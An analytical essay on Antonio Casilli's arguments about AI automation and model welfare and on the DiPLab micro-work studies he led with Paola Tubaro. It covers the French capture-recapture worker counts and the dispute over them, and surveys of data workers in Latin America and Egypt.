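GitHub's recent rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent is a bigger case. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, with a team behind him, drove most of the project in about three and a half months using AI agents. He estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The case shows most of the labor in a large project disappearing instead of moving to lower-paid workers, though it doesn't prove that any programmer lost a job, since GitHub might never have attempted the rewrite without AI.

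Casilli can fall back on a more cautious claim that he has also made for years, that people should fear insecure, fragmented work more than the disappearance of work. Hualde Alfaro, who reviewed the book for a Mexican sociology journal, placed it in the debate about the quality of jobs, not their number. Casilli repeated the cautious claim in an interview that IHU Unisinos (2023) published after the arrival of ChatGPT. It could be true even if AI abolishes a great many tasks, but it is weaker than his claim in the book that automation alters work and does not wipe it out.

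### Is full automation always postponed?

The title of Casilli's *Waiting for Robots* (2025) refers to Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, in which two men wait for someone who never comes. In its summary, the publisher calls robots a promise that is "always postponed" and says that most automation needs human labor "and likely always will".

In the French edition, Casilli went further and called truly autonomous intelligent systems a logical impossibility. He argued that human intelligence changes as people take up new practices, so any artificial copy needs constant updates, which only humans will ever be able to supply.

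I think nothing in the argument supports the last step. AI systems do go out of date as the world changes, but it doesn't follow that a person has to update them. R1-Zero improved by practicing against an automatic check, without anyone showing it how to reason. A system could also learn from new text or the results of its own actions. Even if some human contribution always remained necessary, it might take only a few thousand people, which wouldn't reassure everyone else.

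Casilli's earlier judgments about what machines couldn't do are a reason for caution here. In his 2015 chapter, he wrote that even the most advanced AI of the day was unsuited to making playlists or recognizing faces in photos, both of which software now does routinely.

Full automation still hasn't arrived. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of those two-to-four-hour tasks. Across its research tasks, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The company also keeps making promises. In September 2026, it said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This fits Casilli's picture of automation that is always still to come, but in the same month OpenAI said that it had met its previous goal, an "automated research intern".

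The claim is easiest to defend if "full automation" means that machines do everything without human help. But that is also when it is least informative, because companies can always need some human help and still automate most of what people now do for a living.

### Casilli on AI welfare

Casilli's concern for data workers also explains his hostility to *model welfare*, the field of research into whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. He attacked the field in *The Rank Hypocrisy of “AI Welfare”* in September 2025, after *Wired* ran an article about whether AI should have the right to strike and join unions.

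Casilli's main charge is that the technology companies supporting this research are hypocritical. He writes that they have spent years fighting unions and outsourcing traumatic moderation work for very little money. He describes lawyers and police harassing his film crew in Kenya to keep them from speaking to union leaders. He says that giving rights to the product and not to the people who make it is like Nike asking everyone to forget the sweatshop workers and think about the rights of sneakers.

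He also believes that the research serves to draw attention away from working conditions and help companies avoid regulation, especially labor regulation. Here he borrows from Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, who argued in 2021 that companies neutralize criticism by funding their weakest critics. Casilli distrusts the field's independence because many of its researchers have ties to AI companies.

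The sneaker comparison assumes that AI systems can't suffer any more than sneakers can, but whether some future system could is disputed, and it is the question the researchers are asking. Their funding is a good reason to read the work carefully, but it doesn't settle that question. Casilli also overstates his opponents' position. He presents *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) as saying that anyone who doesn't treat language models as living, feeling beings is no better than someone who harms animals. The paper argues only that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally relevant interests in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it.

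Concern for AI systems also doesn't have to reduce concern for workers. People can oppose both factory farming and sweatshops, and a company can study its models' welfare while paying its moderators properly. Casilli could answer that journalists and regulators have limited time, so a fashionable worry may crowd out an urgent one. That is possible, but his essay gives no example of data workers losing money, protection or a hearing because of model welfare research.

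His criticism of the companies can be valid even if his criticism of the research isn't. A firm that worries publicly about its software while obstructing a union has its priorities badly wrong. But a company could adopt all the remedies he lists, which are living wages, collective bargaining, safety and accountability, without closing its model welfare program.

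## What have the research groups he founded with Paola Tubaro done and found?

Casilli and Tubaro worked together on censorship, eating disorders and online privacy before they turned to platform labor. Tubaro is a research professor at the CNRS and belongs to CREST, a center for economics and statistics in the Paris area. According to ISRF's *Professor Paola Tubaro*, she trained as an economist, gradually became a sociologist, and studies social networks to understand markets and organizations.

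Their research program, DiPLab, began with a project on platform labor in France that ran from 2017 to 2019. The trade union Force Ouvrière, France Stratégie (a policy unit attached to the French prime minister) and a social science center at Paris-Saclay helped pay for it. Later money came from France's national research agency, a Brazilian state foundation and the CNRS.

Casilli and Tubaro jointly led the first team of ten researchers and have co-written most of DiPLab's main publications. Tubaro has since led several projects on inequality and poverty among online micro-workers. Casilli has done more to bring the results to a wider public, through films, op-eds and testimony.

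### Micro-work in France

*En la trastienda de la inteligencia artificial* (2019) is a condensed Spanish version of a French report by Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues. They identified 23 platforms that offered micro-work in France. On one of them, Foule Factory (later Wirk), which accepted only French residents, they paid workers to fill in a questionnaire and got 908 usable responses. They also interviewed 92 people, 73 of them micro-workers, and analyzed 153,000 messages from a forum where people compare ways to earn money online.

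In *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI possible?* (Casilli, 2019), a message to the Nexa Center's mailing list, Casilli reported that 56% of respondents were women, 63% were between 25 and 44, and more than 22% lived below the poverty line. Respondents earned an average of €21 a month from micro-work, though in very rare cases someone made €2,000. Half worked less than three hours a week for the platform, while a small minority worked 20 to 60 hours.

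Women often fitted micro-work around unpaid work. Those without a job spent 22.6 hours a week on housework, more than twice as much as men in the same position. Some women did micro-tasks on top of a job and housework, which Casilli and colleagues call a "triple presence".

Most workers didn't know which company they were working for, or why it wanted the task done. One young woman had to outline a tomato in a photograph and couldn't see the point, since anyone can recognize a tomato. Others tested a game in which they moved toward characters with French names and away from characters with North African names. The instructions called it a university study, but the workers suspected that they were helping to build something racist. The task resembles a standard psychological test of bias, so the instructions may well have been true, but the workers had no way to check.

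### Counting the micro-workers

The French study became best known for its attempt to count micro-workers using several methods. One of them, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count fish. Suppose 200 people answer a survey on a platform. A few weeks later, 150 people answer a second survey there, including 30 who also answered the first. Since 30 is a fifth of 150, the first 200 were probably about a fifth of everyone on the platform, which gives an estimated total of 1,000.

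*How many people microwork in France?* (Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli, 2019) estimates the number of people on Foule Factory from two rounds of responses. The first round had 505 responses and the second, 23 days later, had 492, with 89 people in both. This gives 505 × 492 / 89, or about 2,792 people, compared with the 50,000 the platform advertised.

The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the rounds and that everyone is equally likely to respond. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who checks the platform all day is more likely to appear in both rounds than someone who visits once a month. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Le Ludec and colleagues corrected for it by multiplying the result by 1 + Var(*a*)/E(*a*)², where *a* is a person's propensity to take part. The more people differ in that propensity, the larger the correction.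 They got 6,531 people when they estimated the differences from their own survey and 34,166 when they used values from a study of Mechanical Turk, so the estimate depends heavily on how they model people who rarely take part.

They then produced three figures for the whole country, covering seven platforms:

- **About 15,000 "very active" workers.** They assumed that the 2,792 people on Foule Factory, 5.6% of its advertised membership, represented the same share of French accounts everywhere.
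- **About 50,000 "routine" workers.** This figure comes from web traffic data on how many people in France visited the platforms' worker pages each month.
- **About 266,000 "casual" workers.** Here they took the platforms' worldwide registrations and estimated the French share from web traffic. If 29% of a platform's visitors came from France, they counted 29% of its accounts as French.

In each case they subtracted 16.6%, the share of survey respondents who used more than one platform. Dividing by 1.27, the average number of platforms per respondent, would have been more exact, but that only lowers the largest figure to about 251,000. A bigger worry is that 41% of the French accounts came from one platform, ClixSense, which claimed seven million members worldwide.

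### The dispute over 250,000

In February 2019, *Le Monde* reported in a headline that France had more than 250,000 micro-workers. A month later, in *Emportés par la foule*, Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2019), three French social scientists who had been studying the same platform, argued that the true number was at least ten times smaller. The 250,000 were people who had once opened an account, including those who left immediately and never came back.

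In the summer of 2018, the researchers ordered 1,000 responses to a five-minute questionnaire on Foule Factory. The task paid €1.50, which was generous for the platform, and it was often the only one available. They received 305 responses in the first 24 hours but needed 64 days to reach 1,006. They concluded that between 1,000 and 3,000 people had used the platform during those two months. Two-thirds of the respondents earned less than €5 a month there.

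They also thought DiPLab had mislabeled its lowest figure. Capture-recapture estimates how many people use a platform during the study, not only the most active, so 15,000 was a plausible total for France with occasional users included. Even that might be too high, because DiPLab had told people who answered the first questionnaire not to answer the second, which reduces the overlap between the two groups of respondents and raises the estimate.

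Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli weakened their claim about the 260,000 in *Counting 'micro-workers'* (2020). They described them as "registered" and said that many do few tasks. They now only "speculate" that there are 15,000 very active workers. They defended the large number by arguing that dormant accounts are useful to platforms, which advertise them to clients and can call people back when work comes in. One interviewee had started again after a reminder email. This is a good reason to count dormant accounts, but not to call their holders workers.

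Their article is less convincing on the technical objections. Tubaro and colleagues still treat long visits as a sign that most visitors are working, although their critics had pointed out that a few people who stay logged in all day can raise the average. They also describe the capture-recapture experiment without mentioning that participants were told to answer only once.

The critics were right about the headline, but their later work supports DiPLab's concern about the people who do depend on micro-work. In *De la foule à la première ligne*, Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2023) found a small "front line" of more active workers on Foule Factory among many very occasional ones. Fewer of these active workers had secure jobs, and they included many women without employment. The three researchers also warned against using the word "micro-worker" both for the 250,000 account holders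 and for the survey respondents who earned €21 a month, because a reader could easily conclude that 250,000 people in France were earning €21 a month, which nobody had found.

### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

DiPLab also classified what micro-workers do for AI. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, distinguish three roles.

In *preparation*, workers produce or label the examples a system learns from. On Foule Factory, people could earn 20 cents for a minute of recording French sentences to train voice assistants. In *verification*, workers check what a finished system does, such as whether a search engine returned sensible results. In *impersonation*, they do a job that the customer may believe software is doing, such as identifying what is in a blurred image. The roles can overlap because a company can use a worker's corrections to train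 the next version.

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* presents micro-work as a structural part of AI production that won't disappear when the technology matures. Its classification of this work can't establish that micro-work will last, because it describes what workers were doing at one time.

### Madagascar, Latin America and Egypt

DiPLab then studied data work abroad. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) compares France with Venezuela, Brazil and Madagascar. In Madagascar, where the researchers did fieldwork in 2021–22, access to computers and the internet is very unequal, and data work mostly comes through local companies. These companies already sold telephone support and data entry to French clients before they added data work. The researchers therefore see data work there as a continuation of older outsourcing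 between France and its former colony.

In Latin America and Egypt, they again surveyed people on platforms. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, including Casilli and Tubaro, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey, supplemented by focus groups. The French survey is included here for comparison.

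| Country and survey date | Responses | Women | University degree | Average monthly pay from data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | 908 | 56% | 43.5% | €21 |
| Argentina, 2021–22 | 220 | 30% | 41% | $83 |
| Brazil, 2023 | 477 | 64% | 43% | $112 |
| Venezuela, 2021–22 | 214 | 36% | 63% | $70 |
| Egypt, 2024 | 639 | 24% | about 70% | $59 |

The Argentinian respondents mainly wanted dollars. Inflation was reducing what their wages could buy, and the unofficial exchange rate made a small dollar income worth much more than it would be at a bank. More than half saved what they earned. Few tried to live on it, partly because tasks were unreliable and getting paid was complicated.

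In Brazil the work attracted poorer people, especially mothers, who could do it from home between other duties. Almost 40% of the women relied on it as their main income, compared with 24% of the men. Unusually, women earned slightly more than men, partly because they logged in more often.

Venezuelan workers depended on data work most. It was the main source of income for three-quarters of them, at a time when the average local wage of $138 a month didn't cover a family's basic food. Many had degrees in engineering or computing. They rarely needed this knowledge for the tasks, but it helped them cope with power cuts, old computers and payment restrictions. Tubaro and colleagues call this a kind of "virtual brain drain", since trained engineers were spending their time on low-paid tasks for foreign companies.

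In Egypt, 83% of respondents said that financial need was their main reason for doing the work. Their hourly pay of $1.22 was slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01, but they worked on platforms for only 12.3 hours a week on average. The report's emphasis on their earning less than half the minimum wage of $147 a month is therefore a little misleading. The bigger problem is that the work is scarce and irregular, and many respondents' earnings fluctuated sharply from month to month.

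The Egyptian report also claims that hourly rates have been "frozen" since 2018, yet it compares $1.22 with an International Labour Organization (ILO) figure of $4.43, which would be a large fall. The $4.43 is a worldwide average that leaves out unpaid waiting time. Tubaro and colleagues cite a more suitable figure from the same ILO research, $1.33 an hour for Africa, and compared with that, pay has hardly changed.

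Workers also had trouble collecting their pay. One Egyptian worker described waiting 39 days for an intermediary to release a payment to PayPal, and then until the start of the next month for PayPal to send it on. In the survey, 120 people had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect their pay. A focus group member said that when some workers complained together about a pay cut, the platform banned them.

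### What platform surveys can show

Nobody has a complete list of data workers to sample from at random, so Tubaro and colleagues write that statistical representativeness hardly applies to their surveys. The results can depend heavily on the choice of platform. Most workers on Foule Factory were women, but an earlier study that DiPLab cites found that 74% of French workers on Mechanical Turk were men.

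The same problem makes it hard to follow changes over time. In 2024 Casilli and Tubaro carried out a European survey for Force Ouvrière in which 58% of micro-workers were men and half were under 28. The workforce may have become younger and more male since the French survey, or the researchers may have reached different platforms and countries.

The surveys are also paid micro-tasks, so people who log in often are more likely to see them, and people who have given up won't see them at all. The Egyptian questionnaire had 133 questions and took about half an hour, which probably put some people off. A survey on a platform can't reach the employees of a Malagasy outsourcing company. The samples therefore don't support multiplying the average earnings by the number of registered accounts, or treating the share of women in a sample as the share in a country.

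Large differences between countries are more trustworthy, especially in Latin America, where the team used nearly the same questionnaire each time. Data work was the main income for 75% of the Venezuelan respondents and 31% of the Argentinian ones, a gap that fits both the interviews and the state of the two economies. The researchers surveyed people again in 2022 to see whether the pandemic explained their earlier results. Many had left by then, but fewer had in Argentina and Venezuela, where the economic crisis continued.

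### The International Network on Digital Labor

Casilli and Tubaro's other group, INDL, is a forum for researchers from many institutions. It grew out of a European network that began with a workshop in Paris on 21 February 2017. In 2020–21 ISRF funded Casilli and Tubaro's project to make the network, which was still informal, more solid. They wanted researchers from different disciplines and countries to share concepts and contribute to policy.

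The network now holds regular conferences. At INDL-8 in Bologna in 2025, Raymond and Tubaro presented research on how Egyptian workers maintain a professional identity on platforms. The September 2026 conference took place in Geneva at the ILO, the United Nations agency that sets international labor standards.

### Films, testimony and proposals

DiPLab's findings first reached a large audience through the disputed count of micro-workers in France, which *Le Figaro* and the news channel BFMTV also reported. In June 2019 France Stratégie, one of the study's funders, co-organized an international conference on micro-work. The documentary *Invisibles* followed in 2020. Some sources date the second film, *In the Belly of AI*, to 2024 and others to 2025.

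Casilli testified to the French parliament about Uber in May 2023, and that November he published an op-ed proposing protections for data workers. Unlike his earlier work with Tubaro on eating disorders, neither has had a documented effect on legislation. In 2024 he and Tubaro co-wrote a report on the data workers behind European AI for the Left group in the European Parliament.

In DiPLab's Egyptian report, Raymond and colleagues ask governments to count data workers in official statistics, give them access to affordable local banking, and make it easier for them to register their activity and obtain social security. They ask platforms to pay at least the minimum wage, calculate working time fairly, limit clients' freedom to reject finished work, and explain how they distribute tasks. They also want mediation when workers and clients disagree.

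Egypt's new labor law, passed in 2025 before the report came out, does little of this. It creates a fund for irregular workers but places no obligations on platforms, and its minimum wage covers only workers with a conventional employer. Extending the minimum wage to platforms would help the worst-paid workers, but average hourly pay is already above the national average, and it wouldn't solve the shortage of tasks. Rules on unpaid waiting and rejected work would probably do more to raise workers' take-home pay.
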